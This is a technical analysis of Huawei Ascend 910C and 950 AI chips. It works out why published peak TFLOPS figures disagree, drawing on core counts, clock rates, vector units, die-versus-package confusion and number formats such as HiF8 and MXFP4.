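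Comparing the two chips gives weak evidence that the 910C has 25 cores per die. The 910B's 259 TFLOPS is 88% of its matrix-only peak of 295, and the laboratory used the same version of Huawei's software on both chips. If the 910C also reached 88%, its matrix-only peak would be 369 TFLOPS per die, which is what 25 cores would deliver at 1.8 GHz. But the two chips may not reach the same utilisation, and a difference of four percentage points would make the 24-core figure correct.

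The result sets a lower bound on the clock speed. Running a matrix multiplication at 324 TFLOPS requires at least 1.65 GHz on 24 cores, or 1.58 GHz on 25, even if no core ever waits for data. Without a record of the clock during the run, an observer can't tell whether the chip ran at the minimum speed and was always busy or ran faster and was sometimes idle. The 910B result is similarly limited. It requires at least 1.58 GHz on 20 cores, so it is consistent with both the 1.65 GHz in Huawei's documentation and CSET's correction to 1.8 GHz.

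A timing test like the one Shan and Patel ran on the Ascend 950 would settle whether a die has 24 or 25 active cores.

### How far software can hide the peak

How close the lower bound comes to the chip's peak depends on the program used to measure it. In the laboratory's tests, the same chip achieved 324 TFLOPS when multiplying full matrices but only about 0.7 to 1.5 TFLOPS when multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers.

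Memory explains most of the difference. A 910C die can fetch 1.6 terabytes per second, so it must perform about 235 operations per byte to reach 376 TFLOPS. By the laboratory's formula, multiplying two square FP16 matrices with N rows each takes N/4 operations per byte, so memory stops being the limit at around 940 rows. Multiplying a matrix by one column takes about half an operation per byte in 32-bit arithmetic, however large the matrix is. At 1.6 terabytes per second, this would give 0.8 TFLOPS. Some runs were faster, which the team attributed to the chip reusing data held in on-chip memory.

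The number format matters too. The 910C reached 132 TFLOPS in HF32, a format that Huawei's chips use for faster 32-bit matrix arithmetic. HF32 runs at half the FP16 rate, so doubling this result would suggest an FP16 speed of 264 TFLOPS, well below the 324 TFLOPS that the team measured directly.

A tester who tries only the largest matrices can underestimate a chip's peak. With Huawei's own library, 32-bit matrix multiplication on the 910B dropped by almost a third, from about 65 to 45 TFLOPS, when the matrices grew beyond 20,000 rows. The team suspected that the library was dividing them up badly.

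This division into blocks is called tiling, and it is the subject of *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nanjing University and Huawei. Each core works on one tile of the result at a time. Larger tiles let the core reuse each number more often, so doubling a tile's height and width halves the total data the core has to read. But a tile's running totals should fit in a small buffer beside the matrix unit, and if the tiles are too large, there may be too few to occupy every core. On an Nvidia GPU, the hardware handles much of the data movement, whereas on an Ascend chip the programmer has to schedule each transfer explicitly.

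Zhou and colleagues wrote software that chooses the tiling and instruction order for each matrix shape. Across 80,000 shapes, it was on average 1.85 times as fast as Huawei's standard library on the same hardware. For any shape with a gain that large, the standard library could have reached at most 54% of the peak. Many of these shapes were long and thin, as in recommendation systems. The team notes that ordinary tiling already comes close to the peak on a 4,096×4,096 square matrix, so square matrices are better for inferring a specification.

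A tester can also remove some of the software's overhead by timing multiplications of two sizes and taking the difference between the times. Huawei's table includes two pairs of multiplications that differ only in K. For M = 7,168 and N = 4,096, utilisation rises from 79.4% to 82.7% when K doubles from 4,096 to 8,192. The longer run has twice the arithmetic but takes only 1.92 times as long, which suggests that each run spends a fixed amount of time starting and finishing. The added arithmetic ran at about 649 TOPS, or 86% of Huawei's INT8 peak. The same calculation for the other pair gives 85%.

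Half of 649 TOPS is about 324 TFLOPS, the speed that Pengcheng Laboratory measured in FP16. A match this close is partly luck, but the two groups used different programs and number formats, so the agreement is some evidence that both came near a practical limit of the chip.

### The claim of 60% of an H100

Before Huawei's paper appeared, the best-known performance figure for the 910C was a claim attributed to DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, that the chip delivered 60% of an H100's performance in inference (running a finished model, as opposed to training one). According to xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*, the reports have since been deleted and no details are available. Without them, the claim fits almost any peak. Even on the generous assumption that both chips reached the same utilisation, the result depends on which formats and which H100 the testers used:

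| What the 60% might compare | Implied FP16 peak of the 910C |
|---|---|
| Both chips in FP16, H100 SXM | 593 TFLOPS |
| Both chips in FP16, H100 card | 454 TFLOPS |
| 910C in INT8, H100 SXM in FP16 | 297 TFLOPS |
| 910C in FP16, H100 SXM in FP8 | 1,187 TFLOPS |

xpu.pub considered the 60% in line with the two chips' relative BF16 peaks, but the site had no peak from Huawei to work with. It expected the 910B to be about 25% faster than the original 910 and described the 910C as essentially two 910Bs. Starting from the original's advertised 256 TFLOPS, this gives 320 per die and 640 per package, or 65% of an H100. But Pengcheng Laboratory measured 324 TFLOPS on one die, so 320 is too low to be the peak, if only narrowly. With Huawei's 752 TFLOPS the ratio is 76%. The claim and the estimate seemed to support each other because both were low.

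Inference speed also depends heavily on the test conditions. To generate each token, a chip has to read a large part of the model from memory, so memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed. The 910C has almost the same bandwidth as the H100 SXM, at 3.2 terabytes per second against 3.35. The time allowed for each token also matters, because a looser limit lets the chip serve more users at once and do more arithmetic on each number it fetches. In Huawei's paper, the 910C generated 538 tokens per second when each user's next token had to appear within 15 milliseconds, and 1,943 when the limit was 50. With shorter prompts it reached 2,733, about five times the lowest figure.

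The paper's comparisons with Nvidia vary almost as much. The 910C read prompts at 90% of the speed of an H100, and at either 72% or 140% of the speed of an H800, depending on which of DeepSeek's published H800 figures is used. The paper gives both Nvidia chips the same FP8 peak, and multiplying it by these ratios would put the 910C's INT8 peak anywhere from 1,430 to 2,780 TOPS. Huawei's figure is 1,504 TOPS.

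The ratio of two chips' measured speeds can come close to the ratio of their peaks if the test is limited by arithmetic, uses the same number format on both chips, and runs well-tuned software on each. The paper's attention test meets these conditions. The H800 reached 66.7% of its 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOPS, or about 660 TFLOPS. One 910C die reached 246 TFLOPS, which makes 492 for the package if both dies run equally fast, or about 75% of the H800's speed. Applying that ratio to the H800's peak gives 737 TFLOPS for the 910C, 2% below the 752 that Huawei stated.

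## Ascend 910C: why published peaks disagree

Huawei gives the 910C a peak of 752 TFLOPS, while other sources state or imply figures from 708 to about 800, all for the same two-die package in dense 16-bit arithmetic. Small differences in core count, clock rate and counting method can explain that range. A much larger disagreement comes from CSET, which believes Huawei cut the top 910C from 50 cores to 24. That cut would roughly halve the chip's peak.

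### Two estimates from outside Huawei

The highest figure, about 800 TFLOPS, comes from Lennart Heim, who researches computing power and AI policy. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C Takes on NVIDIA as China’s AI Race Heats Up* (2025) repeats the figure from the technology site Wccftech, which had cited Heim's social media account. According to the TrendForce article, the 910C combines two 910B chips, reaches 800 TFLOPS in FP16 and is nearly 80% as fast as an H100.

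TrendForce published this figure on 13 March 2025 and described the 910C as an upcoming chip, so it is best treated as a forecast, although the article's phrase "reportedly hitting" makes it look more like a test result. The forecast required little knowledge of the 910C beyond its number of dies. CSET lists the fastest 910B at 400 TFLOPS, and doubling that for two dies gives 800, or 81% of the H100's 989.

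On 16 April 2025 SemiAnalysis put the CloudMatrix 384 at 300 PFLOPS of dense BF16, or 781 TFLOPS for each of its 384 chips. Tom's Hardware's comparison lists 780 TFLOPS per chip, which is almost certainly the same estimate rather than independent confirmation, since 384 × 780 TFLOPS is 299.5 PFLOPS.

### Huawei's total for 384 chips

Huawei later gave the same total. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote speech on 18 September, gives up to 300 PFLOPS for the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which holds up to 384 Ascend 910C chips and is the hardware behind Huawei's CloudMatrix384 cloud service. Huawei had launched the machine in March, before SemiAnalysis wrote about it, so SemiAnalysis may have taken the total from Huawei. In that case, the per-chip figures of 780 and 781 TFLOPS and the 300 PFLOPS total all come from one Huawei statement.

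Xu did not give the number format, but it must be a 16-bit one. If the total were for INT8, each package would have an FP16 peak of only about 390 TFLOPS, but Pengcheng Laboratory measured 324 TFLOPS on just one of the package's two dies.

Rounding could explain the gap between this total and Huawei's own 752 TFLOPS per chip. At 752 TFLOPS, 384 chips have a peak of 289 PFLOPS, which a speaker might round up to 300. But Xu rounded down the totals for two other systems in the same keynote. He gave 8 EFLOPS (8,000 PFLOPS) for 8,192 chips at 1 PFLOPS each, which makes 8.19, and 30 EFLOPS for 15,488 chips at 2 PFLOPS each, which makes 31.0. If he also rounded the 910C total down, each chip has a peak of at least 781 TFLOPS. This is weak evidence, because both of the other systems were still in development and their per-chip figures were round numbers too.

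### A lower figure from Huawei's engineers

Another group at Huawei, different from the team that presented the first Ascend 910 in 2019, used a lower peak. *AMLA* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes faster attention software for the chips in CloudMatrix384. The software reached 614 TFLOPS on one package, which the paper gives as 86.8% of the theoretical maximum. This implies a peak of about 707 TFLOPS.

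Their table of run times narrows this down. The number of operations in each test is:

**2 × attention heads × new tokens × context length × (576 + 512) × batch size**

The 576 and 512 are the lengths of the lists of numbers that represent a token in the two matrix multiplications. In the largest test, 128 heads, 2 new tokens, a context of 16,384 tokens and a batch of 96 require 876 billion operations. The chip took 1,427 microseconds, which works out at 614 TFLOPS, as the team reported. Repeating the calculation for all 12 tests and allowing for rounding leaves only peaks between 707.6 and 708.0 TFLOPS. The matrix units of two 24-core dies at 1.8 GHz fall inside that narrow range:

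48 cores × 8,192 operations per cycle × 1.8 billion cycles per second ≈ 707.8 TFLOPS

The team also ran the tests on an unnamed GPU with a stated peak of 989 TFLOPS. Applying the same method to the largest of those tests gives that figure, which confirms the operation count.

Liao and colleagues give the core count but write the clock rate only as *f*. Their results imply a clock rate of 1.8 GHz. Huawei's 752 TFLOPS fits the same clock rate and 48 cores if the vector units are included. The two groups of Huawei engineers, writing about the same machine a few months apart, therefore appear to have used the same hardware figures but differed on whether to count the vector units.

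The second group uses the matrix-only peak because their software keeps the matrix units busy while the vector units work in the background, so the speed of the matrix units sets the limit. This choice also makes their result look better, since 614 TFLOPS is 86.8% of the matrix-only peak but 81.6% of 752 TFLOPS. It is still the fairer basis for their comparison with Nvidia, whose 989 TFLOPS peak covers only the Tensor Cores.

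In a footnote, Liao and colleagues describe the H800's 660 TFLOPS in attention as 80% of its "throttled" peak, which implies a peak of about 825 TFLOPS at the lower clock that chip could hold. They give no throttled peak for the Huawei chip, which either held 1.8 GHz throughout or had a utilisation above 86.8% at the clock it actually ran.

The 708 TFLOPS, like the 752, is a denominator that Huawei's engineers calculated. The 614 TFLOPS is a measurement, so the package's true peak is at least that high. This rules out a peak of 593 TFLOPS, which comes from reading the claim of 60% of an H100 as a ratio of the two chips' FP16 peaks.

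### Three configurations and two ways of counting

The last figure is 758 TFLOPS, twice the 378.9 per die that Pengcheng Laboratory published in July 2026. All the figures fit into a small grid. Each row below is a possible configuration of the whole package, and the two middle columns give its peak in TFLOPS with and without the vector units:

| Cores and clock | Matrix units only | With vector units | Published figures that fit |
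|---|---|---|---|
| 48 cores at 1.80 GHz | 708 | 752 | 708, implied by Liao and colleagues (September 2025); 752, from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (June 2025) |
| 50 cores at 1.80 GHz | 737 | 783 | 780, from SemiAnalysis (April 2025); 781, implied by Xu (September 2025) |
| 50 cores at 1.85 GHz | 758 | 805 | 758, from *Ascend to Science* (July 2026); about 800, from Heim (March 2025) |

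The highest peak in the grid is 14% above the lowest. Including the vector units adds 6.25%, having 50 cores instead of 48 adds 4.2%, and raising the clock from 1.80 to 1.85 GHz adds 2.8%. Compounded, these increases account for the entire difference.

Huawei's 752 and the laboratory's 758 fit different hardware, even though they are close. The laboratory's 758 and Heim's 800 differ by almost 6%, but both could describe a chip with 50 cores running at about 1.85 GHz.

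A fit does not prove that an author used that configuration. Heim could have doubled 400 TFLOPS without considering a clock rate, and SemiAnalysis could have divided a total by 384. Core count, clock rate and counting method can all vary, so other combinations also fit. For example, 48 cores with vector units would give 781 TFLOPS at 1.87 GHz. The fit for Liao and colleagues is the strongest in the grid because they state the number of cores and their 12 tests nearly rule out any other clock rate.

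### Does each die have 24 or 25 active cores?

Several Huawei sources support 24 cores per die. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* lists 24. Liao and colleagues also list 24, and their formula for overlapping computation with memory traffic uses 48 for the package. A sample configuration file in a Huawei manual lists 24 too, but it does not name the chip, so it is weaker evidence than the two papers.

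The evidence for 25 cores is weaker. The table in *Ascend to Science* labels its core counts "nominal", which suggests that they came from a specification. The table's other arithmetic peaks are not independent evidence, because they all follow from the same two inputs, the count of 25 and the 1.85 GHz clock. The 94.7 TFLOPS for 32-bit matrix arithmetic is a quarter of the FP16 figure, and the 11.8 TFLOPS for 32-bit vector arithmetic is what 50 vector units would deliver at that clock.

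Both core counts may be correct for different bins, as they seem to be for the 910B1. In that case, Xu's "up to 300 PFLOPS" would describe the best version of the SuperPoD, with 50 cores per package, and the 752 TFLOPS given by Huawei's engineers would describe the version in Huawei's cloud, with 48. No public document confirms this.

An uncertainty range can hide the difference between bins. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* gives the 910B a peak of about 400 TFLOPS with an uncertainty of 6%, which it states as 353 to 399 TFLOPS. That range is centred on 376, the peak of the 24-core version, so the paper's estimate of 400 falls just outside it. Doubling the range for a two-die package gives 706 to 798 TFLOPS, which covers every figure in the grid except Heim's 800 and the nearby 805. The 6% range works well for differences in counting, cores and clock among the fastest models,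 but it would exclude slower ones, such as the 910B3 at 313 TFLOPS and the 910B4 at 280.

The column that includes vector units better reflects how Huawei advertises peaks. CSET found that Huawei included them for the 910B, and Glenn K. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI hardware, describes the peaks in Huawei's white paper for the later Ascend 950 as combined matrix and vector figures. The matrix-only column is better for comparisons with Nvidia. It puts the 910C at 72% to 77% of an H100. Including vector units for Huawei's chip but not for Nvidia's raises that range to 76% to 81%.

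### CSET's 24-core note

Counting 24 cores per die instead of 25 changes the peak by 4%, while CSET's reading of the documents would halve it. CSET noted in a footnote that the later count of 24 for the 910C1, the fastest model, matched the 910B1's, and took this as a sign that Huawei had cut the 910C to the 910B's level.

If the whole package had 24 active cores, its peak at 1.8 GHz would be 376 TFLOPS including the vector units, and the 910C would be no faster than a 910B2. Measurements rule this out for the chips in Huawei's system. To reach 614 TFLOPS, 24 matrix units would need a clock of at least 3.1 GHz, about 1.7 times the highest rate that fits any published figure for these chips. Even at 1.85 GHz, the package needs at least 41 active cores to reach 614 TFLOPS.

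SemiAnalysis's supply estimates are consistent with two dies per package. It wrote that TSMC had provided 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Those figures match only if each 910B uses one die and each 910C uses two (0.8 million + 2 × 1.05 million = 2.9 million). The two-die count is an analyst's assumption here, so it is weaker evidence than the measurement.

The most likely explanation is still that the 50-core figure covered the whole package and the 24-core figure only one die. Huawei's revision of the 910B1 from 25 cores to 24 supports this, because the same revision to each half of the 910C would leave 24 cores per die. This would also explain the match CSET noticed, because both products contain the same die.

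The original 50 in the earlier documents could also have been the number of vector cores on one die, since a die with 25 matrix cores has 50 vector cores. CSET described the figure as a count of AI cores, which makes this less likely, though Huawei uses several names for its cores and whoever compiled a table could have mixed them up. No one outside Huawei can rule out that the company once planned a 910C with a single active die. However, the evidence shows that the 910C packages in Huawei's system have far more than 24 active cores.

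### When half a chip counts as a processor

Huawei's own terminology makes this mistake easy. Huawei's page on assigning jobs to servers, *A200T A3 Box8 SuperPoD/Atlas 800I A3 SuperPoD/Atlas 800T A3 SuperPoD*, says that two "Ascend AI processors" form one "HiAM module" and that each server contains eight modules, and therefore 16 processors. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes a server of the same generation as having eight NPUs, each with two dies. The numbers match if a module is the package and an "Ascend AI processor" is one die.

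Users see the difference when they request processors for a job. According to Huawei, a job can ask for a single processor, which is half a package, but a job that needs an even number must take whole modules. If processors 0, 2, 3 and 4 are free and a job needs two, it can only have 2 and 3, because 0 and 4 belong to different modules. Software treats the two dies of Nvidia's B200 as one device, so someone used to Nvidia's chips has little reason to expect this.

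The physical design may explain why Huawei's software keeps the two halves separate. According to TrendForce, the 910C uses two silicon interposers (thin slices of silicon that connect a die to its memory) joined through an ordinary package substrate, a simpler arrangement than Nvidia's. Each die also has its own 64 GB of memory, according to Liao and colleagues, so half a package has nearly everything in a complete 910B.

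"Per processor" can therefore mean half of what a buyer would call a chip. Confusing the two units can make a result too low or too high, and so can confusing INT8 with FP16:

| Mistake | Result | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Treating 24 cores per processor as the whole package | 376 TFLOPS per package | 752 TFLOPS |
| Multiplying the package peak by 16 processors per server | 12 PFLOPS per server | 6 PFLOPS |
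| Multiplying the package peak by 768 processors in the full system | 578 PFLOPS | 289 PFLOPS |
| Reading the package's INT8 peak as FP16 | 1,504 TFLOPS | 752 TFLOPS |

Benchmarks carry the same risk. A tester who reserves one processor and runs a large matrix multiplication may be measuring only one of the 910C's two dies. Pengcheng Laboratory measured 324 TFLOPS on one die, which is 33% of an H100's peak; two dies at that speed would reach 66%. The laboratory made the distinction clear by labelling its 910C column "per die". If someone copied the numbers without that label, the 910C would seem only 28% faster than the 910B in the next column, instead of more than two and a half times as fast.

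The package's FP16 peak is 752 TFLOPS and one die's INT8 peak is 752 TOPS, because a die has half the package's silicon but runs INT8 at twice the FP16 rate. A second source that lists 752 therefore does not confirm that the figure is FP16 per package.

The product name can also mislead. Both papers by Huawei's engineers call the chip "Ascend 910", without the C. Someone who looked up that name could find the 256 TFLOPS that Huawei advertised in 2019 and conclude that a measurement of 614 TFLOPS was impossible. References to two dies, 24 matrix cores per die or CloudMatrix384 show that the chip is the 910C.

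### Telling a few per cent from a factor of two

As with the 910B3, the ratio between two published peaks is a first clue to why they differ. A ratio near 1.06 suggests that one source included the vector units, and one near 1.04 or 1.03 suggests a different core count or clock. These differences can add up or cancel out, so two sources can disagree about the hardware even when the ratio is close to 1. A ratio near 2 almost always means that one source gave the peak for a die and the other for a package, or that one gave the INT8 peak and the other the FP16 peak. No plausible change in clock or core count could double the peak of the same package.

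The two kinds of error also need different remedies. An analyst who cannot tell whether the 910C has 48 or 50 cores can give a range, such as 708 to 805 TFLOPS, that probably contains the true peak. A range does not help when two figures differ by a factor of two because one is for a die and the other for a package. The average of 376 and 752 is 564 TFLOPS, which describes neither and is below the speed that Liao and colleagues measured. The only remedy is to find out whether the source's figure is for a die or a package.

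The choice of peak affects estimates of national computing power. According to Lockwood, Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of its 384-chip systems by September 2026. A total of 1,000 full systems would contain 384,000 chips, equivalent to 275,000 to 313,000 H100s across the range of peaks in the grid. Using the peak of one die for each package would give only 146,000.

The larger error can also reverse a comparison between systems. At any peak from 708 to 805 TFLOPS per package, a full CloudMatrix 384 totals 272 to 309 PFLOPS, well above the 180 PFLOPS of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. At 376 TFLOPS per package, the total would be 144 PFLOPS, and Nvidia's system would appear ahead.

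## Ascend 950: from keynote figures to a white paper

Huawei published more about the Ascend 950, the 910C's successor, than about any of its other chips since 2019. A white paper on its architecture lists core counts and a peak for each number format. It omits the clock rate, but the peaks are detailed enough for readers to calculate it.

### One promise, three bins

In the September 2025 keynote, Xu promised that the 950 would deliver 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in MXFP4. These figures covered two products with the same compute dies. The 950PR, meant for processing prompts and for recommendation systems, has cheaper, slower memory than the 950DT, which is meant for generating replies and for training.

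The white paper divides these products into bins. A complete chip has up to 36 active cores, each with one Cube matrix unit and two vector units. Peaks are in TFLOPS:

| Active cores | FP16 | FP8 | MXFP4 | FP8 compared with 1 PFLOPS | Available as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 547 | 1,034 | 2,007 | 3% above | 950DT |
| 32 | 486 | 919 | 1,784 | 8% below | 950DT, 950PR |
| 28 | 425 | 804 | 1,561 | 20% below | 950DT, 950PR |

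Only the 36-core 950DT meets what Huawei promised. The smaller bins, which include every version of the 950PR, fall 11% or 22% short of 2 PFLOPS in MXFP4. The first product was the Atlas 350, a plug-in card that Huawei launched on 20 March 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026). The card uses the 28-core 950PR, so Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) gives it 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4.

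Huawei's product pages for 950DT systems don't mention bins, but dividing each system's totals by its number of chips shows which bin it uses. Huawei lists the Atlas 650E, a server with eight 950DTs, at 12.48 PFLOPS in MXFP4, 6.43 in FP8 and 3.40 in FP16. That is 1,560, 804 and 425 TFLOPS per chip, which matches the 28-core bin. Huawei lists one 64-chip cabinet of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD at 114.1, 58.8 and 31.1 PFLOPS, or 1,783, 919 and 486 TFLOPS per chip, so the cabinet uses the 32-core bin. Neither system contains the version that meets the keynote figure.

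Rounded totals are less reliable. The SuperPoD page also advertises up to 1 EFLOPS (1,000 PFLOPS) in FP8 for 1,024 chips, or 977 TFLOPS per chip. Chips from the 32-core bin would total 0.94 EFLOPS, so Huawei either rounded up or was referring to the 36-core bin. An analyst who used only this total would overestimate the FP8 peak of the cabinet's chips by 6%.

### Working out the clock

Huawei has included the vector units in its stated peaks since the 910B, as CSET found, and the white paper's figures for the 950 include them too. On this chip the Cube runs FP8 at twice its FP16 rate and MXFP4 at four times that rate. If the vector units add the same amount in every format, the peaks are:

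- FP16 = matrix share + vector share
- FP8 = 2 × matrix share + vector share
- MXFP4 = 4 × matrix share + vector share

Subtracting the FP16 peak from the FP8 peak cancels the vector units' contribution and leaves the matrix units' FP16 contribution. For the 36-core bin, this is 1,034 − 547 = 487 TFLOPS, so the vector units contribute the other 60 TFLOPS of the FP16 peak.

The clock follows if the Cube still performs 8,192 FP16 operations per cycle. Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 351x*, a programming manual, supports that figure: the Cube multiplies two 16×16 FP16 blocks in one cycle. The manual doesn't name the chip, but its description matches the 950, including two vector units per Cube, memory access in 128-byte pieces and support for Huawei's HiF8 format. Then:

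487 trillion operations per second ÷ (36 cores × 8,192 operations per cycle) ≈ 1.65 GHz

The MXFP4 peak plays no part in this calculation, so it can test the split between matrix and vector units. The other two bins give almost the same clock:

| Active cores | Matrix share in FP16 | Vector share | Clock | Calculated MXFP4 peak | Published MXFP4 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 487 TFLOPS | 60 TFLOPS | 1.651 GHz | 2,008 TFLOPS | 2,007 TFLOPS |
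| 32 | 433 TFLOPS | 53 TFLOPS | 1.652 GHz | 1,785 TFLOPS | 1,784 TFLOPS |
| 28 | 379 TFLOPS | 46 TFLOPS | 1.652 GHz | 1,562 TFLOPS | 1,561 TFLOPS |

The calculated MXFP4 peak is 1 TFLOPS too high each time, which suggests that Huawei dropped the decimals instead of rounding. A clock of exactly 1.65 GHz and 512 FP16 operations per cycle in each vector unit reproduce all nine published peaks once the decimals are dropped. For the 28-core bin in FP16, for example:

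28 cores × (8,192 + 2 × 512) operations per cycle × 1.65 billion cycles per second ≈ 425.8 TFLOPS

The peaks determine only the product of the Cube's width and its clock rate, so the agreement does not by itself prove that the clock runs at 1.65 GHz. A Cube twice as wide at 0.825 GHz would give the same figures. The programming manual makes that unlikely, and Huawei's documents also list 1.65 GHz for the 910B4.

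The vector figure is less certain. According to the manual, a vector unit processes 256 bytes per cycle, or 128 FP16 numbers. Counting a multiplication and an addition for each gives 256 operations per cycle, half the number that the published peaks require. The 950's vector units may be able to carry out two such instructions at once, which would be consistent with Xu's promise that the chip would devote more of its circuits to vector processing.

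Including the vector units therefore raises the FP16 peak by 12.5% on the 950, compared with 6.25% on the 910B. It also makes the FP8 figure a mixture of formats, because the manual lists 8-bit integers, FP16, BF16 and FP32 for the vector unit, but not FP8. The 1,034 TFLOPS "in FP8" evidently consists of 973 TFLOPS of FP8 matrix arithmetic and 61 TFLOPS of 16-bit vector arithmetic. Even the 36-core version falls just short of 1 PFLOPS in FP8 if only the matrix units are counted.

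### How Huawei tests the peak

Huawei notes below the Atlas 650E's specifications on its product page that the theoretical figure "may have a deviation of less than 1% in actual tests". Huawei's *Atlas 800 AI Server* page, which also lists the machine, calls this an error of under 1%.

Even if the Cubes ran without interruption, an ordinary matrix multiplication would reach only 89% of the stated FP16 peak and 94% of the FP8 peak. The note can therefore be accurate only for a test that counts the throughput of both kinds of unit.

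Huawei's *Computing Power Test* describes a program that runs small matrix multiplications and vector operations millions of times. Its sample output for the 950 gives 804.040 TFLOPS in HiF8 and 1,561.195 in MXFP4. The formula gives 804.250 and 1,561.190 for the 28-core bin at 1.65 GHz. The sample also lists 504 million runs. The program's default is 6 million on each matrix or vector core, so the chip had 84 cores (28 Cubes and 56 vector units), which confirms the bin.

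The run times suggest that the program reaches its total from matrix and vector tests run one after the other. In the MXFP4 test, each run multiplies a 512×64 matrix by a 64×128 matrix, which takes a Cube 256 cycles. If each vector run covers the 32,256 numbers that the manual lists for FP16, it takes 126 cycles at 512 operations per cycle. At 1.65 GHz, six million runs of both would then take 1,389 milliseconds one after the other, close to the 1,386 that the sample lists. Side by side, they would take 931 milliseconds.

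So the program apparently times the Cubes and the vector units in turn and adds their speeds. If so, the chip never ran at 1,561 TFLOPS during the test. A sample for an older server fits this pattern. Its figures match eight 910B3s, and its run time of 1,702 milliseconds is close to the 1,706 that consecutive tests would take. The HiF8 sample, at 2,320 milliseconds, fits only if its matrices were twice as large as the manual states. The manual may list the wrong size. If the listed size is correct, HiF8 ran no faster than FP16 and the printed speed is wrong.

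These examples come from Huawei's own manual, so they are weaker evidence than an outsider's benchmark, but they help in interpreting one. The manual recommends testing below 90°C because a hotter chip may lower its clock. Someone who runs Huawei's program on a cool chip should expect almost exactly the advertised peak. That result would confirm the core count and the clock, but not the combined speed.

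### Which formats the chip supports

The white paper lists TF32, FP16, BF16, FP8, MXFP8 (FP8 with a scale factor shared by each block of numbers), HiF8, INT8 and MXFP4 for the Cube. The programming manual's list is shorter and lacks MXFP8 and MXFP4. If a chip has no circuits for a format, software can still store numbers in it and convert them before each calculation, which saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic. The published peaks suggest that the white paper is right about MXFP4, because the MXFP4 peak is higher than the FP8 peak, and a Cube that first converted the numbers to FP8 could not exceed its FP8 rate.

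A format with fewer bits is not always faster. Huawei's specification for the Atlas 350 lists the 6-bit format MXFP6 at 804 TFLOPS, the same rate as FP8, probably because the chip handles 6-bit numbers in its 8-bit circuits. Scaling the FP8 peak inversely with the number of bits would have given an estimate about a third too high.

HiF8 is Huawei's own 8-bit floating-point format. It comes from a project that HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design company, began in 2021, according to *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning* (2024). An ordinary floating-point format reserves a fixed number of bits for the fraction, which determines how finely it can distinguish neighbouring numbers. HiF8 varies that number with the size of the value. *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (2026) gives the rule, where *e* is the power of two at or just below the value:

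| Size of *e*, ignoring its sign | Fraction bits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 3 | Between 8 and 16, steps of 1 |
| 4 to 7 | 2 | Between 64 and 128, steps of 16 |
| 8 to 15 | 1 | Between 512 and 1,024, steps of 256 |
| Above 15 | 0 | Powers of two only |

HiF8 would store 10 exactly but round 100 to 96 and 1,000 to 1,024. The design suits neural networks because most of their values cluster near the middle of the range, where HiF8 is most precise.

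Xu described HiF8 as having precision close to FP16 and efficiency comparable with FP8. The efficiency claim agrees with the white paper, which gives HiF8 the same peak as FP8. The precision claim cannot be true of individual numbers, because between 1 and 2 FP16 has 1,024 values and HiF8 has only eight, the same as the FP8 type with three fraction bits. The claim could be true of a finished model's answers, but that depends on the model and on how engineers convert it, so it needs testing case by case. Models run on two chips with equal "8-bit" peaks may therefore give answers of different quality.

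The same is true of 4-bit formats. MXFP4 uses one scale factor for 32 numbers, Nvidia's NVFP4 uses one for 16, and Huawei's HiF4 works in blocks of 64. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) explains that HiF4 should suit Huawei's hardware because a processing element in the Cube takes in 256 bits at a time, exactly one block of 64 four-bit numbers, whereas NVFP4 would need four groups and more multiplications by scale factors. The paper provides evidence about training in the format, but states that it includes no measurements of area, power or throughput.

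Xu's keynote could mislead readers about whether the Ascend 950 supports HiF4. One passage lists HiF4 among the formats of Huawei's newer chips, "starting with the Ascend 950 chips", while another introduces it with the Ascend 960. The white paper does not list HiF4 for the 950, so the first passage must list the formats of the newer chips as a group, not those of each chip.

Comparisons can also omit the number format. Tom's Hardware reported the Atlas 350's 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4 together with Huawei's claim that it was 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20. If that ratio referred to FP4, the H20 would have an FP4 peak of 544 TFLOPS, but it belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which has no FP4 circuits. Dividing the Atlas 350's FP16 peak of 425 TFLOPS by 2.87 gives 148 TFLOPS, the FP16 peak usually listed for the H20, so Huawei most likely compared the two in FP16.

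### "Roughly half" an H100

Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the 950 delivers roughly half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The estimate is a ratio of peaks: 1 PFLOPS in FP8, from the keynote, divided by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS, or 51%. Using the white paper's figures changes it somewhat. The last column leaves out Huawei's vector units, because Nvidia's figure covers only its Tensor Cores:

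| Active cores | FP8 peak as a share of an H100's | Matrix units only |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 52% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | 44% |
| 28 | 41% | 38% |

"Roughly half" is fair for the best version. For the Atlas 350 and the Atlas 650E, two-fifths would be closer.

Epoch AI also uses the keynote figure to estimate Huawei's total output. It expects Huawei to make 750,000 950PRs, 320,000 950DTs and 430,000 910Cs in 2026, together equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Counting every 950 at 1 PFLOPS and every 910C at about 780 TFLOPS in FP16 reproduces that total. But Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs shipping in 2026 have 96 gigabytes of memory, and the two Huawei systems listed with that amount use 32 and 28 cores. With 28-core 950PRs and 32-core 950DTs, the total falls to about 790,000. Leaving out the vector units on all three chips lowers it to about 735,000, or 17% below the original estimate. Epoch AI puts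 Nvidia's output at 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output would fall from 3.8% to 3.2% of Nvidia's. This doesn't change Epoch AI's conclusion that Huawei is far behind.

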